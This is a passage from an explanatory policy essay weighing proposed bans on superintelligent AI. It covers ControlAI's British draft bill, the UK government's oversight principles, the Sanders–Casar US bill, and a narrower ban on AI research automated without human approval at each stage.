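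A British ban would also leave most frontier development untouched, because that work is mainly done in the United States and China. If work in Britain accounted for 5% of the risk of extinction, a perfectly enforced ban could remove at most that 5%, and less if the work moved abroad. ControlAI accepts this in its draft bill, which would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban. The best argument for the bill is therefore diplomatic. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and it could hardly ask other countries to forbid something it allowed at home. The strongest objection is that Britain might lose research and influence while no other country followed.

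Britain's government has become more worried since it refused to support the bill. Burnham told MPs at the hearing on 30 November that the AI Security Institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He responded with four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Reports and outside checks can be justified with far less certainty than a ban, so this response fits the institute's evidence fairly well. It would fit better if the government had also said what evidence would lead it to adopt stricter measures.

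In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban with a much broader definition. According to their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, it would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. A court might well find that some models already on sale in 2026 meet that description. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set its rules. This would give the agency time to prepare, but slow appointments or a budget dispute could extend the pause for years without any new evidence of danger.

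A narrower prohibition would be easier to justify. ControlAI's draft would make it a crime to substantially automate AI research without a person approving each important stage. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, also thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. No company can do this yet, so banning it would disrupt little current work. The ban could expire after a year unless the legislature renewed it. Legislators would still have to decide where ordinary automation ends, because AI already writes much of the code at the companies that build it.
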